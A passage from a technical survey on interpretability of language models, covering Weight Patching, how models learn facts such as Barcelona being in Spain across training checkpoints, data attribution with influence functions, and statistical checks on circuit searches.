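Sun and colleagues' Weight Patching method does not require training a new association. It starts with a base model and a specialized version that has been trained further, copies one component's weights from the specialized version into the base model, and measures how much of the new ability appears on a fixed input. Copying the weights of a component that only relays a signal should have little effect, because the base model does not yet produce that signal.

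For an attention head, Sun and colleagues copy the query and output weights but not the key and value weights, which several heads may share. For a neuron, they copy the output weights and both sets of input weights, one of which acts as a gate in these models.

They studied instructions such as writing an answer entirely in capital letters. A single output token cannot show whether the model is following such an instruction, so they measured an internal state. They averaged the difference in the specialized model's residual stream between prompts with and without the instruction, at a layer where adding this difference to the base model restored the behaviour best. Let $F(M, x)$ be the similarity between this direction and the stream of model $M$ on input $x$. The effect of component $c$ is

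$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{\,c \leftarrow \text{spec}},\, x) - F(M_{\text{base}},\, x)}{F(M_{\text{spec}},\, x) - F(M_{\text{base}},\, x)}\right]$$

where $M_{\text{base}}^{\,c \leftarrow \text{spec}}$ is the base model with the specialized weights of $c$. If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the specialized one and 0.3 after copying, the component restores 0.1/0.5 = 20% of the gap.

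Testing every neuron this way takes too long, so they screen with the same first-order approximation as attribution patching, applied to weights. With $\Delta\theta_p$ as the difference between the two models in weight $p$,

$$F(M_{\text{base}}^{\,c \leftarrow \text{spec}},\, x) - F(M_{\text{base}},\, x) \approx \sum_{p \in c} \Delta\theta_p\, \frac{\partial F(M_{\text{base}},\, x)}{\partial \theta_p}$$

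and dividing by the same gap gives the estimated effect. The table compares the screen with exact tests, averaged over six instructions. The times are for three consumer graphics cards.

| Model | Top 20 heads in common | Top 1,000 neurons in common | Exact test of neurons | Screen of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
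| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

In the larger models, the screen misses about half of the top neurons. It is useful for finding candidates, but a neuron's absence from its list is weak evidence that the neuron doesn't matter.

### Sources, routing and execution

Sun and colleagues also copied each component's activation from the specialized model into the base model on the same input, to compare the results with those of copying weights. For the capital letters instruction, the two tests identified mostly different components. Copying activations had its largest effects at attention heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons, while copying weights more often identified neurons in shallow layers.

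Switching off a few of the middle heads sharply reduced the model's ability to follow the instruction, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Both switching off and restoring the shallow neurons had large effects. These results suggest that the shallow neurons are the source of the signal and the middle heads route it. The middle heads also attended to the instruction much more than the same heads in the base model did, which supports this distinction. Another group of neurons, in later layers, seems to turn the signal into output. Switching these off quickly destroyed the behaviour, and restoring them recovered much of it.

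They also traced back from the 20 most important middle heads to the neurons that supply them. Depending on the model, an average of 34% to 37% of these neurons were also among those selected by copying weights. This supports the link between sources and heads, though some overlap is expected because both scores multiply the same weight differences by gradients. Restoring groups of neurons gave stronger evidence. The 2,000 neurons selected for one instruction usually restored that instruction better than they restored the other five, so they carry more than a general tendency to follow instructions.

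Much of the detailed evidence comes from the capital letters instruction in the smallest model. The experimenters tested six instructions, all ones for which they could extract a strong enough direction. They could not detect the effects of components after the measured layer, because the weights of those components cannot change the state at that layer. Copying one component at a time may also miss weights that work only together. Sun and colleagues saw signs of such cooperation, as switching off a small set of shallow neurons could cause a sudden collapse even though no single neuron was responsible for the behaviour.

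Weight Patching locates only what the further training changed, which is the main obstacle to using it for Barcelona. If both models store the fact that Barcelona is in Spain in identical weights, copying those weights changes nothing and their score is zero. In the invented network, suppose further training had only taught head C to copy countries in a new type of prompt. Weight Patching would then identify C. This correctly locates the new ability, but the link between Barcelona and Spain is still stored in A.

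A suitable pair of models would have to differ in whether they have learned the fact. One could teach a base model the country of an invented city and copy components from the trained version back into the original, though a fact added this way may not be stored where ordinary training would store it. Using checkpoints from before and after a model learned about Barcelona would address the original question more directly, but many other weights also change between them, so the test would need control facts that the model already knew at the earlier checkpoint.

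## Tracing how the association formed during training

There are three ways to study how the model came to link Barcelona with Spain. Researchers can compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training. They can also insert invented facts into the training text and watch the model learn them, or start from the finished model and look for the training documents that contributed to the association.

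| Method | Requirements | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search on checkpoints | Saved weights | When the answer and the components behind it changed | Much else changes at the same time |
| Insert invented facts | Control over a training run | What a single exposure to a fact does | The model may learn real facts differently |
| Trace back to documents | Training text and gradients | Which documents push the model toward the answer | The scores are approximations |

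### When a model starts to recall facts

In the simplest checkpoint studies, researchers ask every checkpoint the same questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,197 facts in 12 languages in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*. They tested checkpoints up to step 400,000 (a step is one update of the weights) from OLMo-7B, a mainly English model whose checkpoints and training text are public. In English, the model answered about 80% of the questions correctly by step 50,000, after roughly 209 billion tokens, and barely improved after that.

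Liu and colleagues attribute most of the differences between facts to frequency, which they measured as the number of training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. The correlation between the probability of recall and the logarithm of this count was weak at step 10,000, 0.95 at step 30,000, and 0.93 at the last checkpoint.

Frequency is less good at predicting whether the model recalls an individual fact. For each language, Liu and colleagues chose the document count that best separated recalled facts from the rest. In English, a threshold of 108 documents classified 82% of the facts correctly, but a rule that always predicted recall would do almost as well. In Arabic, the best threshold classified 83% correctly, and almost all its errors were facts that the model recalled although few documents mentioned them. They attribute such cases outside English mainly to transfer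 from English text. This transfer occurs early in training and mostly for relations that involve names. Their counts can't always separate the languages, since "Paris" and "France" are spelled the same in English and French.

### Inserting invented facts

Thousands of documents may place Barcelona in Spain, so counting them doesn't show the effect of any one document. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, therefore used facts with no other source. They had GPT-4 write passages about fictional entities, such as a government of Mars, and resumed training OLMo checkpoints with these passages in place of some of the normal text. Each passage appeared once, ten times in identical form, or ten times in different words, with 100 steps between exposures.

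Each exposure quickly raised the log probability of the right words. The gain was largest when the test repeated a sentence from the passage, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest when the model had to combine several statements. Then part of the gain faded. If $\ell_0$ is the log probability before the first exposure and $\ell_{\max}$ its peak after the last one, the share that remains $t$ steps after the peak is

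$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t) - \ell_0}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_0}$$

A rise from −8 to −5 followed by a fall to −6 leaves two-thirds of the gain. In the experiments, this share fell along a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time:

$$R(t_1) - R(t_2) \approx a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The model forgets as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. For repeated sentences in the 7-billion-weight model at a mid-training checkpoint, $a$ was 0.25 after identical passages and 0.21 after paraphrased ones. Identical passages produced larger gains at first, but the two groups reached a similar level by step 2,000.

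The larger model gained more from each exposure than a model with 1 billion weights. However, a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues conclude that longer training helps because more facts appear often enough to be learned. They propose a "learnability threshold", an interval between mentions beyond which gains don't accumulate. Suppose the gain from one mention disappears after 10,000 steps. If the text mentions Barcelona's country every 100 steps, the gains accumulate, but if it mentions a village's country every 50,000 steps, each gain disappears before the next mention.

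This could explain why frequency matters so much in OLMo. The threshold is an extrapolation from the fitted lines, and it probably varies with the type of fact and the number of related facts in the text. It also depends on how the model is trained. When the experimenters cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, the estimated number of tokens until complete forgetting fell by a factor of dozens.

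### Why recall can start late

The OLMo checkpoints had been trained on at least 170 billion tokens before any invented facts were introduced. To study how recall begins, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of invented people (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025). The biographies gave each person's name and six attributes, such as birthplace and employer, in varied sentences that always put the name before the attribute's value. For each person, the researchers kept some sentence patterns out of training so that the model could not pass the test by memorizing whole sentences.

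They compared the model's loss on the attribute values with the lowest loss possible without knowing anything about individuals, which is the entropy of the values, $-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$. With four equally common birthplaces, this baseline is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, and a model can go below this only if it has learned where particular people were born.

The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each attribute value was, which took very little time and brought its performance to the baseline. Performance then plateaued for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The model began to link people with their attributes only after this plateau. The pattern held across learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes.

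To find out what changed during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved checkpoints of one model, then trained a second model from scratch using attention weights from a checkpoint in place of its own. The second model learned faster when the checkpoint came from later in the plateau, and it had no plateau when the checkpoint came from after the first model's plateau. Attention from very early checkpoints was worse than attention from an untrained model, apparently because the early model's attention went to the words for the attribute type and too little went to the name. During the plateau, attention from the answer's position to the name steadily increased.

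In the invented network with MLP layer A and head C, training adjusts A by sending the error at the answer back through the layers. Until C connects the answer's position to the city's, little of that error reaches A, so A can hardly learn which country belongs to which city. The parts that move a fact may therefore form before the parts that store it. If a head appears just before the model starts to answer "Spain", that is some evidence that the head made learning possible, but little evidence that it stores the link between the city and the country.

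Attention may be only part of the explanation. Zucchet and colleagues note that a model must also see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the values belong to individuals, which would lengthen the plateau when there are more people. They also found the three phases in recurrent models, which have no attention heads but must still learn to move information between positions. OLMo's immediate response to new facts fits the account if its recall circuits had formed long before. The earliest checkpoint of the 1-billion-weight OLMo learned much less stably, which also fits the account.

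### Uneven and varied training text

Real text mentions some people much more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues imitated this by making the frequency of the person ranked $r$ proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0$ everyone appears equally often, and with $\alpha = 1$ the first person appears ten times as often as the tenth. The plateau was shortest for $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8, presumably because the model can build its recall circuits on a few common people and reuse them for the rest. But the model then takes longer to learn about rare people. Training first on a subset of people and later on everyone combined the advantages of uneven and even frequencies, and left more knowledge in the model at the end.

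Varying the wording of a fact also involves a trade-off. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis trained four-layer transformers on 100 artificial facts. Each fact was a pair of tokens placed in sequences from some of ten templates. The more templates a fact appeared in, the longer the model took to learn it. In some settings, however, a model that saw each fact in only one or two templates never learned to recall it in the others, however long it trained. For short training runs, a moderate number of templates worked best.

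Behnia and colleagues then transplanted parts of a model trained on varied text into one trained on uniform text. Recall in new templates improved only when they replaced both the input vectors and the output matrix. A search that covers only attention heads and MLP layers could miss this cause. The models are tiny and the templates are random sequences, so it is unclear whether the same parts limit recall in large language models.

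### What later training does to stored facts

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new text, is the easiest way to add an invented city to a model, but it can destroy existing knowledge. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new people, recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final loss of knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop.

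The attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, so the models had probably not lost their mechanism for retrieving facts. A small network with one MLP layer and no attention reproduced the main results, which suggests that new key-value pairs overwrite old ones. Overconfidence was a further cause. As soon as the models began to learn facts about the people in the training text, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in it, and fine-tuning first had to correct those answers.

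This affects any experiment that compares a model before and after fine-tuning, including Weight Patching with an invented city. Some of the weight changes may have damaged the model's recall of old facts, so a researcher should check recall of unrelated cities in both versions.

### Following neurons and heads across checkpoints

A researcher can repeat a staged search over time by first measuring the logit difference on the Barcelona prompt at each checkpoint, then running the patching experiments on checkpoints shortly before and after the difference becomes reliably positive. Only unnormalized effects are comparable for checkpoints from before the model learned the fact.

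In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) tracked neurons for 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", during the training of BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. They ranked neurons by how well their activation separated sentences with the concept from sentences without it, and kept the top 500 for each concept in each language. The search for knowledge neurons instead selects neurons by their effect on the model's answer.

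In the untrained model, the first layer contained the most concept neurons. Random weights cannot contain a concept, so these neurons must respond to particular words. This is a good reason to include step 0 in every checkpoint study. The concentration in the first layer grew until step 1,000, but by step 100,000 many of the top neurons were in the middle layers. The languages also came to share more of their top neurons. At the end, two languages shared an average of about 83 of their top 500, while two random sets of 500 from a pool of 50,000 would share about five.

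An intervention supports the claim that the neurons came to represent concepts across languages. Riemenschneider and Frank set the 500 neurons found with Spanish sentences to their typical values for a concept and let the model generate text. At training step 10,000, it generated mostly Spanish. At step 400,000, it generated mostly English, such as a report of earthquakes in Japan, although no English sentences were used to select the neurons. The sharing favours the languages with the most training text, and setting the neurons found with Swahili sentences never produced Swahili text.

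Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for the attention heads that help a model tell apart two meanings of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well the distance between the model's two vectors for "lamb" predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings are. In Pythia models, this measure rose sharply at around steps 1,000 and 2,000, after 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. In the smallest model, with 14 million weights, two heads in layer 3 began attending to the preceding adjective at about the same time.

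Matching curves are weak evidence that the heads caused the improvement, because almost everything in a model changes during early training. The attention of some heads explained up to 77% of the variation in performance over time, but the logarithm of the step number alone explained about 85%. Rivière and Trott therefore ran further tests. When they changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads attended mainly to "of", so it had probably learned to look at the previous word. The other still attended to "friendly". Neither head reliably attended to the relevant word when that word was a verb. In Pythia-410M, several heads passed all these tests.

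They also disabled the heads by setting their query and key weights to zero or returning them to their values at step 1. In the smallest model, the share of performance that remained was 21 and 33 percentage points lower than when they disabled other heads in the same layer. In the larger model, the difference was below one point, and there was none in the best-performing layer, perhaps because the model's 384 heads can replace one another. In the smallest model, one head mattered more early in training and the other mattered more later, so a search of only the final checkpoint could miss the head that first made the ability possible.

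### One set of features for several checkpoints

Tracking learned directions over time is harder than tracking heads. Two sparse autoencoders trained on different checkpoints produce two unrelated lists of features, and feature 500 in one list has no counterpart in the other. A crosscoder solves this by learning a single list for all the checkpoints. Let $x_c$ be the activation of checkpoint $c$ on a given token. The crosscoder computes

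$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^c\, x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W_{\text{dec}}^c f + b_{\text{dec}}^c$$

so every checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder, but they share the feature strengths $f$. Training minimizes

$$\sum_c \lVert x_c - \hat{x}_c \rVert^2 + \sum_c \sum_i f_i\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^c \rVert$$

The second term penalizes using a feature at a checkpoint that doesn't need it. If feature $i$ exists only late in training, its decoder vector can shrink toward zero at the early checkpoints.

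A long decoder vector shows that a feature is present, but the model may not use it. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore estimated with integrated gradients how much removing each feature would change the model's preference for the right answer. They divided the absolute effect at one checkpoint by the sum over all of them:

$$\text{RelIE}_i^c = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_i^{c'}|}$$

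Effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 at three checkpoints give shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, but so do effects of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.006. The experimenters therefore looked only at features with a large enough effect. The formula also uses absolute values, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts at another would appear shared.

They applied this to agreement between subject and verb, using the middle layer of models with about 1 billion weights. Pythia's accuracy on the task rose from near chance after 128 million tokens to above 90% after 4 billion. The most influential features changed as follows:

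| Tokens read at the checkpoints where the feature matters most | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| 1 billion and 4 billion | The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" |
| 4 billion | Plural nouns for people, such as "students" |
| 286 billion | Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" |

Early features tended to respond to particular word fragments and later ones to grammatical categories. New features kept appearing after accuracy had levelled off, so testing the model's answers would not have revealed these changes. In BLOOM, some early features, such as a detector for the main verb in English, worked in only one language, while later ones covered several. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages.

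The direction of change is plausible and appeared in both Pythia and OLMo. However, the examples depend on which checkpoints Bayazit and colleagues chose, and people labelled the features after reading the texts that activated them most. Many features from early checkpoints had no clear interpretation. The study covers grammar, not facts. To trace how a model learned that Barcelona is in Spain, one would train a crosscoder on checkpoints from around the time the model starts answering "Spain", then patch the features that appear between them.

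### From an association back to documents

Data attribution estimates how the model's output would change if training had included more or less of a given document. Retraining the model without the document would be the exact test, but it is far too slow for a large model. Influence functions, which *Traceprop* (2026) credits to Koh and Liang, approximate the result without retraining.

Let $J(\theta)$ be the total training loss, which is at a minimum for the trained weights, so its gradient there is zero. If we add document $z$ with a small weight $\varepsilon$, the new minimum must satisfy $\nabla J(\theta) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z) = 0$. Close to the old weights, $\nabla J(\theta) \approx H \Delta\theta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. The weights therefore move by

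$$\Delta\theta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

and the loss on a query $q$, such as the Barcelona prompt with the answer "Spain", changes per unit of $\varepsilon$ by

$$I(z, q) = -\nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

A negative value means the document makes "Spain" more likely. The matrix $H^{-1}$ reduces the importance of directions in which the loss curves steeply. Suppose a model has two weights, $H$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and the query's gradient is (2, 1). A document with gradient (2, 1) has an influence of −2, and one with gradient (3, 0) has −1.5. A plain dot product would reverse their ranking, giving 5 and 6.

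For a model with 8 billion weights, $H$ would have 8 billion rows and columns. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) made the calculation practical with a method called TrackStar. (Tyler Chang led this work, and Hoyeon Chang led the study of invented facts.) TrackStar rescales each document's gradient with statistics that the training algorithm already collects, then compresses it to 65,536 numbers by random projection. It then corrects for directions common to all queries of the same kind and scales the result to length 1. The influence score is the dot product of two such vectors. For the 365 million passages in the model's training text, the stored vectors took up 87 terabytes.

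The experimenters searched all these passages for the sources of 5,415 facts. For each fact, they used another model to judge whether any of the top ten passages stated it. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each top passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed.

| Method | Facts with a passage that states them in the top ten | Average change in probability |
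|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matching words) | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Searching for words found statements of the fact much more often than TrackStar did, but TrackStar's passages had over 2.5 times as much effect on the model. The test of effect favours TrackStar somewhat, because TrackStar selects passages by their gradients at the final checkpoint and the test then takes a gradient step from that checkpoint. The result is good evidence that TrackStar's scores predict the effect of one more step, but weaker evidence of how a passage affected the model when it was first trained on it.

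### Why the most influential document may not state the fact

A model can become more likely to answer "Spain" without training on text that says Barcelona is there. Text that often names Spain makes that answer more likely in general. Tyler Chang and colleagues found at least a partial match with the answer in 62% of the top passages. Such text could also train the relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found, which make many countries more likely at once. For less common subjects, the model may base its answer on part of the name. The top passage for the city where Alemayehu Shumye died was about a professor with the same first name.

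Other passages support the answer by inference. For a question about one man's native language, the top passage stated he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. Some results are noise, such as a page that repeats "only available in English" many times. It ranked high for the wrong answer "English", probably because the gradients of its many sentences add up.

Very common facts are hard to trace for a different reason. A model that learned early that Munich is in Germany has little to learn from later sentences that repeat the fact, so their gradients at the final checkpoint are small. The top passage for the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra was about an orchestra from Amsterdam. Barcelona's country is probably just as well known, so its most informative documents may be hard to find from the final checkpoint. Computing the scores at earlier checkpoints as well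 could help.

Redundancy makes single documents even harder to interpret. If a thousand documents state that Barcelona is in Spain, removing one changes almost nothing, even though removing all of them might have kept the model from learning the fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses fictitious facts to vary the number of redundant and distracting documents, and reports that both lower attribution accuracy. Tyler Chang and colleagues, however, found that influential passages more often stated the fact as models grew and trained for longer, so the mismatch may be smaller in the largest models.

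Some developers no longer try to estimate influence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls the inverse of $H$ intractable at its scale and instead retrieves training text whose representation is similar to the output's. It describes this as a proxy, not a causal account. Such a tool can find text about Barcelona, but the model may have learned the fact from other documents.

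### Models without public checkpoints or data

Chang and colleagues chose OLMo for their experiments with invented facts because its developers had published the checkpoints, the state of the training algorithm, and the order of the training text. Few models come with all three. Riemenschneider and Frank describe BLOOM as the only recent multilingual model family with public checkpoints, and some of its files appeared to be corrupted.

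Outsiders studying a closed model have no checkpoints to compare, lack the gradients and training documents needed to calculate influence, and can't insert facts into its original training. If a developer publishes only the final weights, outsiders can fine-tune the model on an invented city, but the biography experiments suggest that a model learns differently in fine-tuning than in its first training. They can also count how often public web pages mention Barcelona and Spain together. The count gives a rough idea of how familiar the fact should be, but it doesn't show which of those pages the model was trained on, or when.

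## Checking the result of a staged search

A staged search ends with a short list of components, such as six attention heads and 40 neurons that link Barcelona to Spain. Some may have passed by chance, and an early stage may have discarded others that belong on the list.

### Components that hide each other

Suppose two heads in different layers, R and S, both copy the country to the last position. Let $r$ be 1 if R delivers "Spain" and 0 if it delivers "China", and define $s$ in the same way for S. A later MLP layer needs only one of the two signals, so the logit difference is

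$$m = -3 + 8\,\min(1,\; r + s)$$

We run the Barcelona prompt and give the heads their activations from the Beijing prompt, first one at a time and then together:

| Heads replaced | $r$ | $s$ | Logit difference | Normalized damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | +5 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 1 | +5 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| R and S | 0 | 0 | −3 | 1 |

Neither head has any effect alone, so a search by layers could discard both layers, even though the answer depends entirely on these two heads. Attribution patching on the Barcelona prompt would also score both heads at zero, because when both signals are present, small changes to them don't affect the function's output.

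Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, give a formula for such interactions. They study which neurons a simulated fly nervous system needs, but the formula works for any network whose parts one can remove:

$$\gamma_{ij} = D(\emptyset) + D(\{i,j\}) - D(\{i\}) - D(\{j\})$$

Here $D$ is the damage from removing a set of components. For R and S, $\gamma$ = 0 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. A positive value means that removing both does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. For an MLP layer and the only head that copies its output, removing either one causes damage of 1, and so does removing both, so $\gamma$ = 0 + 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

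Inserting either head's Barcelona activation into the Beijing run restores +5, so patching in both directions reveals R and S. But it can miss heads in other arrangements. For example, a model might answer "Spain" if heads 1 and 2 both deliver their signals, or if heads 3 and 4 both do. Replacing head 1 in the Barcelona run leaves heads 3 and 4 intact, and inserting head 1 into the Beijing run has no effect without head 2. The same is true of the other three heads, so none of the four shows an effect in either experiment. If heads 1 and 3 are in the same layer, though, replacing that layer's output disables both pairs. A large layer effect that no single head or MLP layer accounts for is therefore a reason to test the layer's parts in groups.

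Testing every group is impractical because 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. Random sampling helps little when interactions are rare. In one simulated fly circuit, two essential neurons had a $\gamma$ of −0.89, while 24 random pairs all had a $\gamma$ of exactly 0. It is better to start with components that other evidence points to, such as heads with a large direct contribution but a small patching effect.

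### Compensation after a removal

R and S are both always active, but some other components change their output only when an earlier component is missing, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this self-repair in a 7-billion-weight version of Chinchilla on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the top answer's score with the drop in that score when they replaced the layer's output with outputs from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since a removal can also disrupt later layers.

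To find out why, they recalculated the direct contributions of all later layers after each removal. If $d_l$ is the direct contribution of attention or MLP layer $l$, the compensation for removing layer $k$ is

$$C_k = \sum_{l > k} \big(d_l^{\,\text{after}} - d_l^{\,\text{before}}\big)$$

This effect was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the loss. If such a layer directly adds 2.0 to the score, removing it lowers the score by only about 0.6, so a cut-off of 1.0 would exclude that layer.

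Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the top answer and now lowered it less. At layer 23 of 32, these MLP layers accounted for almost all of the response. A small effect after a removal is therefore weak evidence that the model has a second copy of the fact. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout, which switches off random parts during training, produces backup heads, but this Chinchilla model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues tested only whole layers of one model, so they could not identify which heads compensate.

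Neighbouring layers may also counteract each other when no component has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average cosine similarity between adjacent layers was about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before. Interventions showed that a layer adjusts the strength of its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output. Patching one layer therefore also changes how strongly the next layer corrects it. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, the model used for much of the evidence on patching, so single-layer tests may understate effects more in newer models. Patching adjacent layers together is a simple way to check for this.

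### Associations spread over many components

A threshold can also discard an association that is spread across many components. If 40 layers each account for 2.5% of the gap between two prompts, a 5% threshold excludes all of them.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem among the attention heads of a trained model. It tests function vectors, which represent a task such as naming a country's capital. To build one, researchers average the outputs of selected heads over prompts that contain examples of the task, then add up these averages. Inserting the sum into a prompt without examples should make the model perform the task. In Mistral-v0.3 7B, the vector for capitals had little effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. A search that stopped at the top 30 heads would have missed most of what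 the task requires. The experiments also varied the vector's strength, which makes it less likely that the smaller sums failed only because they were too weak.

### Controls from simulated fly circuits

Mahdavi and colleagues group neurons by type, try removing whole groups, and examine single neurons only in the groups they keep. This resembles a staged search through layers, and they warn that such coarse screening can permanently exclude a distributed circuit. They describe a control that shuffles the neurons' type labels, which preserves the group sizes but not their biological meaning. If the real groups lead to a better result than the shuffled ones, the grouping carries useful information. They report no results for this control.

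In a transformer, one could shuffle the heads into groups the size of the original layers and repeat the search. It would find R and S whenever a group contained both. With 32 groups of 32 heads, two given heads share a group in only about 3% of shuffles, so this takes many repetitions. Because layers run in a fixed order, a shuffled group may also contain heads that feed one another, and their joint effect can then be smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

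Searching in stages has no advantage when an exhaustive search is feasible. On artificial systems with ten units, removing one unit at a time found the smallest sufficient set in all 21 runs, while a staged search over groups of units missed it in 11. In networks of 40 and 60 neurons, the staged search did better than removing one neuron at a time when both were limited to the same number of tests.

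The most useful controls come from a published simulation of fly walking with 4,604 neurons. Earlier work had reduced it to 145 input and motor neurons plus three others. Mahdavi and colleagues tested this result on 32 new settings of the simulation's parameters:

| Neurons kept | Average loss of rhythm | Settings that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Input and motor neurons only | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| Plus the three neurons | 0.017 | 32 of 32 |
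| Plus any two of the three | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| Plus three random neurons | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| Plus 76 random neurons, without the three | 0.912 | 0 of 32 |
| Plus the three and 73 random neurons | 0.009 to 0.024 | 32 of 32 |

The first row matters because the neurons that the search isn't allowed to remove could be enough to reproduce the response by themselves. In another simulated circuit, they reproduced 95% of it, so the search could discard everything else and still appear successful. The average loss can also be low when the circuit fails in some settings. For the published circuit, the loss in the worst setting was 0.332, about 20 times the average.

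These controls also work on transformers because they require only removing parts and measuring the output. The numbers from the fly circuits do not apply to transformers, because those circuits are recurrent simulations, removal means setting a neuron to zero, and the three-neuron result is unusually clean. Earlier researchers had already found the three-neuron circuit with the same simulator and criterion, so confirming it was partly a consistency check.

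### Limiting false findings

If each of 1,024 heads has a 5% chance of passing by accident, about 51 will pass even if none of them matters. Statisticians call the chance of at least one false finding the family-wise error rate. The simplest way to keep it below 5% is to divide the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, but the resulting threshold of about 0.00005 per head would exclude many real effects.

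*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) tests groups of units before single units. The procedure has three steps:

1. On one sample of inputs, build a tree for each layer that puts units with correlated scores together. The top is the whole layer and the bottom is the single units.
2. On a separate sample, test whether a group carries information about the target that the rest of the layer does not.
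3. Divide a group further only if it passes.

A group $C$ in a layer of $M$ units passes if its p-value $p_C$ satisfies

$$p_C\,\frac{M}{|C|} \le \alpha$$

With eight units and $\alpha$ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.025 for a group of four, 0.0125 for a pair and 0.00625 for one unit. If a pair has a p-value of 0.01 and each of its units has one of 0.02, the procedure reports the pair but neither unit.

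The bound follows from the order of the tests. A false finding can occur only if the largest uninformative group above it passes first. These largest groups do not overlap, so their sizes add up to at most $M$, and the chance that any of them passes is at most

$$\sum_C \alpha\,\frac{|C|}{M} \le \alpha$$

In simulations with 32 units, the error rate stayed close to 5%, while choosing the highest-scoring units almost always included a wrong one. The tree also found almost every pair of correlated, near-duplicate units at all sample sizes, whereas testing single units required at least 2,000 samples to do so.

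The main application was to a convolutional network that predicts the activity of zebrafish DNA in 12 cell types. The procedure selected 112 of the network's 352 units across five layers, with at most a 2.5% chance of any false finding. Most selected units in the first layer were specific to one cell type, and they matched DNA patterns known to matter in those cells. Units in layers 2 to 4 often served several related cell types.

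This network is not a transformer, and the test doesn't intervene on it. The scores estimate how much of a prediction passes through each unit, and the test checks whether those scores carry information about the measured DNA activity. Patching a unit that passes the test might therefore have little effect. But the bound requires only a tree fixed in advance and a valid p-value for each group, so one could calculate the p-values from patching effects on new prompts. The bound would still limit only false findings, so the search would miss R and S if no group contained both.

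### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Even a list without false findings may be one of many that fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough to list every candidate in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each possible circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 circuits made no errors. They found an average of 536 ways to interpret the neurons in each of these 85 circuits as logic gates.

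They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved as each algorithm predicts when their values were swapped between inputs. Both algorithms fit the network perfectly, in a combined 159 different ways. Distributed alignment search is evaluated with this type of test, so a perfect score there does not guarantee a unique answer either.

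Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once lowered the number of explanations, which gives some reason to hope that language models are more constrained, since they learn many tasks. The count of 85 also overstates the number of distinct mechanisms if some circuits differ only by superfluous connections, but choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

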